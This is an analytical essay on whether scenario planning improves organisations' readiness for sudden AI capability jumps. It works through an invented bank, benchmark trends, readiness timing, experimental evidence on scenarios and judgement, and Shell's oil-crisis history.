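# Does scenario planning improve organisations' readiness for sudden jumps in AI capability?

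## Scenario planning, capability jumps and what readiness means

Organisations use scenario planning to prepare for an uncertain future. Managers describe a few ways the world could develop, then ask how the decisions they face would turn out in each. Governments and armed forces took up the method in the 1950s, and large companies followed in the 1970s. Some researchers now want governments to prepare for AI in a similar way. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) advise policymakers to consider keeping emergency plans for several scenarios of extreme AI progress and running war games. They reason that if AI systems take over AI research, years of progress could arrive within months, too fast for ordinary policymaking to keep up.

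Whether scenario planning prepares organisations for sudden jumps in AI capability is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how one defines "scenario planning", "sudden jump" and "readiness".

### Scenario planning and its neighbours

A scenario describes one plausible future. Scenario planning means building a small set of contrasting scenarios and testing an organisation's decisions against them. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) stress in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* that this helps managers deal with uncertainty "without trying to predict the future".

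People often use the term "scenario planning" loosely for several other methods. A hypothetical bank shows the differences. It runs its payments on old software and needs about a month to install security fixes. Its directors worry that AI models will learn to break into such software without human help.

| Method | What it is | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A statement of what someone expects to happen, ideally with a probability | "There is a 30% chance that a publicly available model can break into our payment software by the end of 2028" |
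| Scenario planning | A small set of contrasting scenarios, and an examination of decisions against them | Four accounts of the world in 2029, against which the board examines its plan to replace the software |
| Contingency plan | Written steps for one specified event | Who disconnects the payment system after a break-in, and who tells customers |
| Tabletop exercise | A discussion in which participants play decision makers facing an invented crisis | The directors spend an afternoon talking through a break-in |
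| War game | An exercise in which players' choices, usually against an opponent, change what happens next | One team attacks with an AI model, another defends, and each move alters the next |
| Stress test | A calculation or exercise that checks whether an organisation would withstand a specified severe scenario | A calculation of whether cash and staff would last through five days without payments |

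These methods can support each other. A tabletop exercise needs an invented crisis, and a good set of scenarios can supply one. But evidence that one method works is not evidence that the others do. If a bank rehearses a break-in and later handles a real one well, that is evidence for rehearsal, but it doesn't show whether writing four scenarios set in 2029 would have helped.

Planners easily turn scenarios into forecasts. A board that reads four scenarios and plans only for the one it thinks most likely has made a poor forecast, because it has no probability attached.

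### The intuitive logics procedure

Scenario planning as a codified method began in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The French government and the US military were also among its early users, and a separate French school, La Prospective, developed at the same time. Royal Dutch Shell brought scenarios into company planning in the 1970s, and much of the method's fame comes from Shell's account of the 1973 oil crisis. The version that became standard, "intuitive logics", originated with Herman Kahn of RAND and Pierre Wack of Shell.

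Published versions run from five steps to fifteen or more (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019, *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*), but they share a core that starts with a focal decision, the choice the scenarios have to inform. Without a focal decision, a team can write interesting scenarios that nobody can use. The bank's board, for example, must decide by spring whether to replace its payment software, which would take three years, or keep it and spend a smaller sum on faster patching.

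The team then lists the driving forces, which are developments largely outside the organisation that will shape the context of the decision. Most teams work through a checklist of politics, economics, society, technology, the natural environment and law. The bank's list might include how quickly AI models improve at hacking, how willing developers are to restrict their strongest models, who is liable for stolen money, and how many security engineers are available.

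Sorting comes next. Some forces matter a great deal but are fairly predictable (the old software will get harder to maintain every year), and these go into all the scenarios. Some are unpredictable but would hardly affect the choice. What remains are the critical uncertainties, which are both important to the decision and hard to predict. The team picks two that can vary independently. The bank picks the pace of AI hacking ability and the range of people who can use it. Crossing them gives a two-by-two grid of futures:

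| | Only vetted organisations can use the strongest models | Anyone can use them |
|---|---|---|
| **AI hacking ability grows steadily** | Managed change | Constant nuisance |
| **AI hacking ability jumps** | Borrowed time | Open season |

At this stage the four futures are only outlines. In the usual process, as Wright and colleagues describe it, four sub-groups each take one and write it up as a narrative, a chain of causes leading from the present to 2029. In "Borrowed time", for example, a developer might find in 2027 that its new model can break into most banking software, and let defenders use it first. Eight months later, another company might release a comparable model that anyone can download. The group tests whether each link is plausible, meaning that its members can agree it is broadly reasonable. The narrative describes the conditions the bank would face but not the bank's own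 actions, which the group discusses afterwards. Wright and colleagues also recommend that the other sub-groups criticise each finished narrative, because people from a single organisation tend to see the world alike.

The team then tests every option against every future. Replacing the software looks wasteful under "Managed change". Under "Open season" it comes too late, because a three-year project cannot finish before the attacks start. Faster patching helps in every future but is rarely enough. In comparing the options, the team may find a new one, such as a stripped-down backup system to which the bank could move its payments within a day. Teams often score the options with ticks and crosses. Wright and colleagues object that this is too informal, since it offers no way to trade off one objective, such as cost, against another, such as safety.

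Signposts, which come last, are observable signs that the world is moving towards a particular scenario. A signpost becomes useful for a crisis once the organisation turns it into a trigger, a value at which it has agreed in advance to start a specific action. The bank might agree to move from monthly patching to patching within three days as soon as an independent tester shows that a freely downloadable model can build working attacks from published security fixes.

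Nobody assigns probabilities to the scenarios in this procedure, and that choice is disputed. Practitioners of La Prospective and of a more quantitative school look for the most probable future. The case for omitting probabilities goes back to the economist George Shackle, who argued in 1949 that decision makers can never list all possible futures and so cannot spread probabilities over them. He had them judge how far they *disbelieve* in an outcome instead. They can then add a fifth scenario without necessarily changing how plausible the other four look, whereas giving it a probability would mean taking some from the others. Shackle's argument is persuasive for one-off events such as a change in the law, but less so for AI capability, meaning what an AI system can do, because years of test scores allow a forecast with a stated margin of error. The bank can sensibly forecast the pace of AI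 hacking ability and use scenarios for how developers, criminals and regulators will behave.

### Measuring a capability jump

A capability jump is a rise in AI capability that is much larger than an organisation expected over the same period. The same new model can therefore be a jump for a bank but not for the company that trained it. To measure a jump, an analyst needs a record of what the organisation expected beforehand.

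Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes such a record. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The best score has risen at a nearly constant 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. A step of 5 points therefore equals about 130 days of progress at that rate (5 ÷ 14 × 365).

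Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that it scored 174, against 169 for the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra 67 days earlier, on 3 September, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026). In those 67 days, the record rose by about as much as the trend would predict for 130 days.

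Epoch AI's trend, fitted to data from 1 September, put the expected best score for 12 November at 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 scored 6 points above the trend line, about five months ahead of the trend. A planner who looked only at the line would have called this a jump, although the score was still just inside the interval. Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

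The time since the last record can also mislead on its own. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 beat its predecessor by 6 points after 96 days, a gain that would have taken about 157 days at the trend rate. The next record, from Google, added only 2 points in 104 days. Fast and slow stretches partly cancel out, so it makes sense to check a gain against the trend line as well as the time elapsed.

Revisions to scores can also mislead. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166 points, which Epoch AI later revised to 169. Subtracting the old score from Fable 5.2's 174 gives a jump of 8 points, 3 of which come from the revision. A single overall score can also obscure differences between fields. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, the field the bank cares about, where an existing Anthropic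 model had scored 167. Even a record score doesn't mean that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried the two models at the top of the index on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard for an employee.

Scores rose much more steeply on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that AI systems must solve without being told the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, it reported that the leading models scored below 1%. By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark was six months old, too new for anyone to have drawn a trend line, so whether this rise counts as a jump depends on what each observer had privately expected.

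Part of any such rise can come from the test setup, the software that connects the model to the puzzle and controls what it can remember. In July, OpenAI tripled an earlier model's score by changing two settings, which let the model retain its reasoning and compress older material (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Constantin reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when OpenAI's setup replaced ARC Prize's own. Progress should be measured by comparing scores from the same setup, but anyone preparing for an attack should look at the higher figure, because attackers will use the best setup they can find.

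### Jumps in access

So far the jumps have been in what the best model can do, but a defender may care more about who can use it. Wide access can come months after the capability itself, since developers often release strong models in stages or keep them from the public.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's researchers reported a test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. Attackers can study a published security fix to find the flaw, then target users who have not yet installed the fix. This used to take considerable time and skill, or special access to a leading model. In an offline test, GLM 5.3 did it alone, breaking into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, though it failed against Chrome. This was no advance on the capability of the world's best models, but it would have been a jump for the invented bank and would have set off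 its trigger for three-day patching.

The delay between the two kinds of jump is useful to defenders. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the best open-weight model of October 2026 was about as capable in cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. A bank that watches the closed models gets some warning of what anyone will soon be able to download.

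### Readiness as a sum of times

Readiness is the ability to detect, decide and act before serious harm occurs. That makes it a matter of adding up times:

*detection time + decision time + mobilisation time < time to harm*

Timing starts when the new AI capability comes within reach of someone who would misuse it. Detection ends when the organisation knows this. Decision ends when someone with the authority to order a response does so. Mobilisation ends when the people, legal powers and equipment are in place and the response is working.

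Suppose that criminals would need 40 days to turn a newly available model against the bank. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Preparation | Detection | Decision | Mobilisation | Total | Ready within 40 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 days | 10 days | 60 days | 75 days | No |
| Faster decision | 5 days | 2 days | 60 days | 67 days | No |
| Faster decision and mobilisation | 5 days | 2 days | 20 days | 27 days | Yes |

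Directors who have already argued the matter through in a workshop might decide faster, but the faster decision saves only 8 days and the bank still fails. Shorter mobilisation saves 40 days, but it requires earlier spending on a backup system, signed contracts and staff who have practised the move. With that preparation, the bank could still take ten days to decide and finish in 35 days. The bottleneck would be different with other numbers. For example, a regulator with emergency staff on call but no legal power to act might lose most of its time at the decision stage.

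Nobody knows the time to harm in advance, and it could shrink. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half if AI systems fully automated AI research, past returns to research effort held and no other bottleneck appeared. A capability step equal to 130 days of progress at today's pace would then take 13 days, and an organisation that needed 60 days to mobilise would see four more such steps before its first response was working. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data behind this are thin, but their practical point also holds at slower speeds. Some legal and institutional safeguards take years to set up, so they can be ready in time only if the work begins before the jump.

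An early signpost has the same effect, because it lets the bank start mobilising before criminals have the capability. If the bank acts when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, and criminals have to wait six months for an open-weight equivalent, even the unprepared bank's 75 days are enough. But the six months is an estimate, and a criminal may get access to the closed model sooner. Defenders had to take such delays seriously in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview arrived.

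### From a scenario to a better response

For scenario planning to improve readiness, four things have to happen in turn. The scenarios must change participants' judgement, as when the bank's directors start taking "Open season" seriously. The changed judgement must alter a decision, such as the vote on the backup system. That decision must create response capability (the ability to act in a crisis, with the people, powers and equipment needed) and triggers for using it. When the jump comes, the capability and triggers must make the response faster or better.

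Each link in the chain can fail independently. Directors may leave a workshop with new views but pass the same budget as before. They may pay for a backup system that nobody practises using, or agree on a trigger and then ignore it because acting would be expensive. Chermack and colleagues credit scenario planning mainly with effects early in the chain: broader thinking, less overconfidence and more flexible strategies. Those effects could speed up decisions, and also detection, because people notice sooner what they have already imagined. But they don't speed up mobilisation until somebody spends money or changes a rule.

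A good response to a crisis after a scenario exercise is evidence for the method only if the exercise gave the organisation something that contributed to the response and that it would not otherwise have had, such as a budget line, a delegated power or a trigger. A bank that comes through an attack well may have built its backup because a regulator ordered it to. Rich, well-run organisations are also probably more likely both to hold scenario workshops and to cope with a crisis.

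## How scenarios affect the judgement of decision makers

Researchers have seldom checked whether scenario workshops change what the participants think. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) reviewed the literature for *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* and found only three experiments on scenarios and managerial judgement, all with students. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) write that there are 23 distinct ways to build scenarios and that researchers have tested few of them.

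On the evidence so far, scenarios don't reliably make people less sure of themselves, but they do seem to change what people choose.

### Confidence

People who estimate uncertain quantities tend to give ranges that are too narrow. When they say they are 90% sure that a future value will fall within a range, it does so only 50 to 60% of the time, according to *Unpacking the Future*. A bank director might be 90% sure that criminals will need 30 to 60 days to exploit a new model, and so make no plans for an attack that comes sooner.

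In Schoemaker's (1993) *Multiple scenario development*, MBA students chose their own strategic issues and estimated related figures, such as a company's profit margin or market share, with a range around each estimate. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. Schoemaker attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the logical error people often make when they judge a detailed story more probable than a bare statement that the story includes. On this explanation, scenarios counteract overconfidence by making extreme futures seem likelier. But the study had no control group, and the students might have widened their ranges simply because they had thought about the figures for longer.

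Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did use a control group and found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago 50 years ahead. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because only Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting. The two experiments also measured different things: Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek measured confidence, and a person can give a wider range and feel more confident in it.

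Phadnis and colleagues then tested experienced people on real decisions. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that wanted advice on roads, ports and railways for the next 30 years. The participants included heads of haulage companies, transport executives and government planners. Before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. Each expert then spent the morning on one scenario, assigned at random within each type of organisation, and answered the questions again. In the afternoon the whole group compared all three or four scenarios, and the experts answered a final time.

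In the workshop at Washington State's transport department, experts gave 343 before-and-after pairs of judgements. They changed their judgement in 55% of the pairs, but the number of judgements they held with the highest confidence only went from 158 to 157. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016) explain in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, a summary for managers, that 51 judgements fell from this level and 50 rose to it. At an ocean port, where experts gave 285 pairs, average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%.

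These workshops had no control group either, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. People often answer a repeated question differently, so it is hard to say how many of the changes came from the scenarios. The steady average is more informative, and it agrees with a later experiment, similar to Schoemaker's, in which Derbyshire and colleagues could not reproduce his finding.

Scenarios can even make forecasts worse. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) had 68 business students forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets from graphs of the previous 20 weeks. The researchers had generated the graphs by adding random noise to a constant average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. One group saw only the graphs. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product,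 either mild or strong.

Students without scenarios were off by 16.9 units on average, compared with 24.3 for those with mild scenarios and 23.4 for those with strong ones. The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence. Demand for the noisier products had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 units, but the students' answers in all three groups implied a standard deviation of only 5 or 6.

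Goodwin and colleagues think the students favoured whichever scenario matched the latest figure. If last week's sales were above average, the optimistic scenario would have looked right and they would have discounted the other one. Similarly, a planner who had just read a scenario about a jump in AI capability might have mistaken Claude Fable 5.2's above-trend benchmark score for the start of one. The comparison is limited because demand in the experiment never really changed, whereas AI capability sometimes does jump, and then the newest figure deserves extra weight. The students also read short, ready-made texts about the following week, which is very different from holding a workshop on a ten-year investment.

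### Choices

In the port workshop, the experts changed 288 of 404 judgements after working with a single scenario. The direction of the changes depended on how the investment had fared in that scenario. Where the group had found it useful, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% across all investments. Where the group had found it wasteful, 69% of the changes went against it, compared with 53% overall. The workshop's design explains some of this, because the same experts had voted on each investment's usefulness just before they answered. Still, the result is a good reason to show a board more than one scenario. Directors who read only "Open season", the invented scenario in which anyone can download a powerful hacking model, will probably favour investments that work in that scenario.

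People who are already certain are less likely to change their judgements. The port experts changed 37% of the judgements they had been completely certain about, compared with 71% of all judgements. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the study's design could have exaggerated this gap, since someone who is already certain of an investment cannot become more favourable to it. Even so, directors who are certain that no jump is coming most need a scenario workshop, and they may be the least likely to change their minds.

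The most useful result for readiness comes from the workshop at the US Department of Transportation, where 27 experts chose among four ways of funding 13 types of infrastructure, from paying for specific projects immediately to setting money aside without naming a project. Their choices shifted modestly towards flexibility. They picked the least flexible option in 65% of cases before the workshop and in 50% after comparing several scenarios, while support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. Phadnis and colleagues report that chance would produce shifts of this size less than once in a thousand times, but their test understates the uncertainty because it treats the 351 pairs of answers as independent, when each expert supplied 13 of them.

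Two experiments compared scenarios with other planning aids, which is closer to the choice an organisation faces. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found, in a study of 252 graduate management students, that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. A bank's directors show this bias if they approve software that "stops 90% of attacks" but reject software that "lets 10% through". Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves, and completing an elaborate exercise may well raise people's opinion of their decisions without improving them.

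*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts. Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, with several goals to balance and a very uncertain future. They all used a computer tool to explore a large set of options, but one version presented the uncertainty as scenarios and the other as forecasts. The forecasts were best-estimate probabilities, according to Columbia University's description of the research project, also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*.

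Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group was significantly more likely to choose robust strategies, which performed well across the whole range of futures. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the attention this group paid to the worst cases. This is the best experimental argument for using scenarios to prepare for capability jumps, where the worst case may be the one that matters. It doesn't show that the scenario group understood the future better. Extra attention to bad outcomes is worthwhile only when those outcomes are severe and protection is affordable.

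### Why detailed stories seem likelier

The main danger is that a story gains credibility from its details, although each added detail makes it less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in 1994 with support theory. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, *s*. *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* describes support as covering every feeling of evidence in favour of a description, whether it comes from knowledge or from a mental shortcut. The judged probability of A rather than B is then A's share of the total:

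*P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))*

Splitting A into specific parts, A₁ and A₂, reminds people of possibilities that the general description did not bring to mind, so the parts usually have more combined support than A: *s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)*. Because of this unpacking effect, someone who judges the parts one at a time can give them probabilities that add up to more than the probability they gave the whole.

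Suppose the bank's directors put the chance of a jump in AI hacking ability by the end of 2028 at 0.50. Four sub-groups then each write a narrative about one route to the jump and judge how likely the jump is to arrive by that route first. All the figures are invented.

| Route by which the jump first arrives | Judged separately | Scaled down to total 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| A new training method | 0.30 | 0.17 |
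| Much more computing power | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| AI systems that speed up AI research | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Better tools around an existing model | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| **Total** | **0.90** | **0.50** |

Only one route can come first, so the four probabilities should add up to no more than 0.50, but they add up to 0.90. If the directors had asked whether each route would produce a jump at any time before 2029, adding the probabilities would be wrong, because several routes could succeed. Even then, if the routes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 0.64 (1 − 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.85), still well above 0.50.

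The discrepancy can change a decision. A backup system that costs $6 million and would prevent a $10 million loss if a jump occurred is worth buying when the probability of a jump exceeds 0.60. Directors will turn it down if they rely on their overall judgement, but will buy it if they add up the probabilities of the routes to a jump.

Arithmetic cannot show which group is right. The narratives may have inflated the estimates for every route, or the directors may have forgotten a real route when they first answered. Scaling the figures down, as in the last column, assumes that 0.50 was correct.

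Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied political forecasts for two decades, describes scenario exercises with experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts worked through different possible futures for a country and then judged how likely each was. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among "foxes", Tetlock's name for flexible thinkers who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory.

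That is awkward for scenario planners, because foxes were otherwise the better forecasters. When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribes, compared with 19% for hedgehogs, according to Collins's review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The openness that helps people learn from events also seems to make them give too much credence to scenarios.

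According to *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people who saw a second, contrasting scenario made more extreme forecasts from the original one and were more confident in them. Scenarios also affect how far people trust whoever presents them. Avagyan, Camacho and colleagues (2019) found in *The Role of Scenario Presentation in the Selection of Innovation Projects* that decision makers had more confidence in a project team's expertise when its best and worst cases were close together. A security team that honestly shows its board a wide range of futures could therefore lose credibility.

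### Scenarios as a guide to attention

Many scenario planners would reply that the unpacking effect is not a relevant objection, since they never ask for probabilities. In their view, scenarios should direct attention to possibilities and options. Maven's Notebook's *Considering the role of individual cognition when using scenarios* (2023) recommends that planners get decision makers to think about policy options instead of expectations, and that they show uncertainty as differences between scenarios instead of within each one.

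The fisheries experiment supports this reply. Scenarios drew people's attention to bad futures, and people chose strategies that could survive those futures, without having to decide how likely they were. The reply also applies to the bank's cheaper measures. Faster patching helps in all four of the bank's scenarios, so the directors can approve it without agreeing on the chance of a jump.

The backup system is different because it is useful only if the jump comes. A director who votes for it has in effect judged the probability of the jump to be above 0.60, whether or not anyone wrote a number down. A vivid story influences that judgement either way, but its influence is harder to notice without a written number.

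The usual procedure may also not widen attention very far. Planners who follow intuitive logics ask for extreme but "plausible" outcomes because they believe the word "probable" keeps people too close to past experience. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested this belief in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. In a simulated exercise about either further waves of coronavirus or the UK housing market, participants gave high and low values for outcomes such as the number of deaths. Some had to give extreme but probable values, some extreme but plausible values, and others surprising values.

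The "probable" and "plausible" groups gave values that did not differ significantly, and a follow-up analysis showed that participants understood the two words in much the same way. The "surprising" group gave more extreme values. An organisation that wants to prepare for jumps in AI capability should therefore probably ask its staff what would surprise them. However, more extreme values are not necessarily more accurate, and the organisation would still have to decide how much to spend on protecting itself against such extremes.

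### Adding scored forecasts

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021, first published in 2020), Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with probabilistic forecasts. The scenarios describe a range of possible futures, and forecasters then answer precise questions chosen to show which of those futures is approaching. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reported the hope that this would leave leaders less exposed to rare shocks but still able to set priorities.

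Each question has to be clear enough that someone who knew the future could answer it. Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021), a set of slides on the approach, contrasts "Will I fall in love?" with "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" For "Open season", the bank might ask whether an independent tester will report by July 2027 that a freely downloadable model has broken into current banking software, and whether the cost of such an attack will fall below $500 by then. The board can use the forecasters' probabilities as signposts. A change on one question is weak evidence, but if the probabilities rise on several, the board has a reason to bring forward its spending.

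Once the answers are known, a Brier score measures how good the forecasts were. For a yes-or-no question, one common version adds the squared errors on "yes" and on "no". A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance scores 0.18 if it doesn't happen (0.3² + 0.3²) and 0.98 if it does (0.7² + 0.7²).

Forecasters can do well by this measure. According to the Treasurers Roundtable slides, the top 2% in the first year of a large geopolitical forecasting tournament averaged 0.25 and beat CIA analysts with access to classified information by 30%. The tournament's training took less than an hour a year. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes one version, which taught forecasters to develop scenarios, including best and worst cases, and to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. Adding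 up the probabilities would have revealed the bank's mistake immediately, because the four routes total 90% and the directors' own estimate leaves 50% for no jump, which makes 140%.

Scoring can also show, over time, whether the routes or the overall judgement deserve more trust, but it takes many questions. If the jump comes, a forecast of 0.90 scores 0.02, where lower is better, and if it doesn't, the same forecast scores 1.62. A forecast of 0.50 scores 0.50 either way. A single outcome can therefore separate the two forecasts widely without proving much about which deserves more trust. Large jumps are rare, so forecasters have to build their record on smaller and more frequent questions, such as next quarter's benchmark scores. Whether skill on those carries over to a rare jump is uncertain. Scenarios are still needed to suggest questions that forecasters might otherwise not think to ask.

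The tournament results are also evidence for forecasting alone, not for combining it with scenarios. A proper test of the combination would give some teams scenarios, some teams forecasting questions and others both, and compare their decisions. Good Judgment, the company Tetlock co-founded, promotes the combined method alongside its own forecasts and training, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Still, the proposal addresses the main weakness of scenarios, and an organisation that already holds scenario workshops could add a dozen scored questions without much trouble.

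### After the workshop

Nearly all of these experiments recorded what people thought shortly after one session. In the transport workshops, participants completed the final questionnaire within a week. Phadnis and colleagues say that nobody knows how long the effects last once managers return to their daily work, or whether using scenarios repeatedly, as at Shell, would have different effects. The experts in their study were also not responsible for what happened to their recommendations. A manager who has to defend a budget may be less willing to pay for flexibility.

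Some management researchers object to laboratory experiments altogether. Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that simplifying an organisation for the laboratory removes the complexity that determines how it behaves. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that scenario planning works through many steps and social interactions, but they compare it to a treatment that combines several drugs. Doctors still test each drug separately, even if they expect the combination to do more. This is a fair defence of the experiments as tests of judgement, but it doesn't make them tests of detection, mobilisation or anything else an organisation has to do in a crisis.

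*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) comes closest to testing how people behave after a shock. Participants played a business game over several rounds in which conditions changed and they had to abandon their original strategy to succeed. Those who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. Unlike real organisations, however, the players had no staff to retrain or contracts to break.

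The exercise helped less when players had done very well with their old strategy. If monthly patching has kept an organisation like the invented bank safe for years, a scenario workshop might help its directors least, even though they would have the most to unlearn when AI capability jumped.

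## What scenario planning has changed in companies

Royal Dutch Shell is the best-known company to have used scenarios before a sudden shock. In September 1972, its planners described a possible oil crisis. Thirteen months later, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and crude oil rose from around $2.50 a barrel to $11 within weeks, according to Shell's (2013) history of its scenarios.

Shell's managers changed some decisions because of the scenarios, but they changed fewer before the shock than people often claim. The evidence from other companies is more limited.

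### Shell before the oil crisis

Pierre Wack, who led the planners, wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that his team's first set of scenarios, in 1971, failed. The first assumed no surprises, the second a tripling of the tax that oil-producing countries took, the third slow growth, and the fourth a shift to coal and nuclear power. Top managers could not use them because they set out the uncertainties without giving anyone a basis for judging them.

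The team then worked out what each producing country would want. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would gain more by raising prices than by pumping more oil. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but could not usefully spend the income. Wack concluded that no country had both plenty of oil and a use for all the money, so none had a reason to meet the growth in demand that Shell's plans assumed. This reasoning was closer to a forecast than a scenario. By 1973, Wack regarded a disruption as certain, and only its date, size and people's reactions as uncertain.

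In September 1972, Wack presented six scenarios in two families. In the first family, supply fell short in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, and the scenarios differed in whether companies, governments or nobody solved the problem. In the second family there was enough oil, and Wack included it mainly to show how much would have to go right for that to happen. One of its scenarios required large oil finds in every region at once, producers willing to run down their reserves for money they couldn't use, and no wars or accidents in a world without spare capacity. A manager who wanted to keep building refineries as before now had to defend all three of these unlikely conditions.

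In response, Shell's top managers extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger national companies, and had the planners warn the governments of oil-importing countries. Much less changed at lower levels of the company. Wack found that "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He doesn't explain how he counted, but he had good reason to give a higher figure.

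The planners then tailored the message to each audience. They told oil production managers to expect to lose most of their concessions soon. They told refiners and shippers to expect low growth, so a year or two of rising demand would no longer make up for building too much. They added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. An organisation reluctant to pay for protection against a jump in AI capability could estimate its own regret in the same way.

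Shell's warnings to governments achieved little. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) uses British archives to trace how the government in London responded. Shell's David Barran warned the prime minister, Edward Heath, in the autumn of 1971. Victor Rothschild, a former Shell research director who ran Heath's think tank, followed up with a written briefing, but Heath shelved it because he worried it would confuse ministers. The trade department expected oil prices to fall. Shell's head of planning presented the scenarios in Whitehall in December 1973, after the embargo had begun, and the head of the civil service slept through most of the talk.

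### What Shell did differently

Shell's clearest decision before the embargo was to diversify. Turnbull dates this to 1967, when the planner Ted Newland first warned of a crisis, and lists investments in nuclear fuel, South African coal mines and a metals group. Scenarios are supposed to change decisions, but one decision they changed at Shell was a costly mistake. Jefferson (2022), who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that the scenario work led the company to buy half of a nuclear reactor company, Gulf General Atomics, in 1973. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought back the stake in 1981.

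Most of the benefits that Shell describes came after the shock. Its history puts the gains from selling refineries, or not replacing them, at billions of dollars, but gives no calculation. Wack reports that the crisis affected each country differently, so Shell delegated more decisions to its national companies, which helped it adjust faster. Jefferson gives a smaller example from 1975, when Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion because sales had picked up. The scenarios for the next five years helped him persuade its planners that customers were only refilling their stocks. This is easier to believe than the billions because it concerns one identifiable decision, although Jefferson is the only source for it.

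### Why historians and insiders disagree

The scenarios were right that oil prices would rise, but wrong about when and by how much. Jefferson notes that in the most extreme scenario in Shell's January 1973 planning book, oil rose only to $6.15 a barrel, little more than half the price it reached the following winter. He recalls giving Barran a guess of $10 to $12 before joining the company. If he remembers correctly, one expert's guess was closer to the actual price than any of the scenarios.

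Insiders also disagree about the dates of the planners' work. Wack's most famous image is "the Rapids", in which Shell is a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. He places it in 1973, before the embargo, while Jefferson dates the term to a planning book of October 1974. If Jefferson is right, the image described a crisis that had already begun. Even so, Shell's planners had warned of a crisis in time. In a paper of May 1973, they described an oil shortage that threatened the industrial economies, though they conceded that this was "an extreme assumption".

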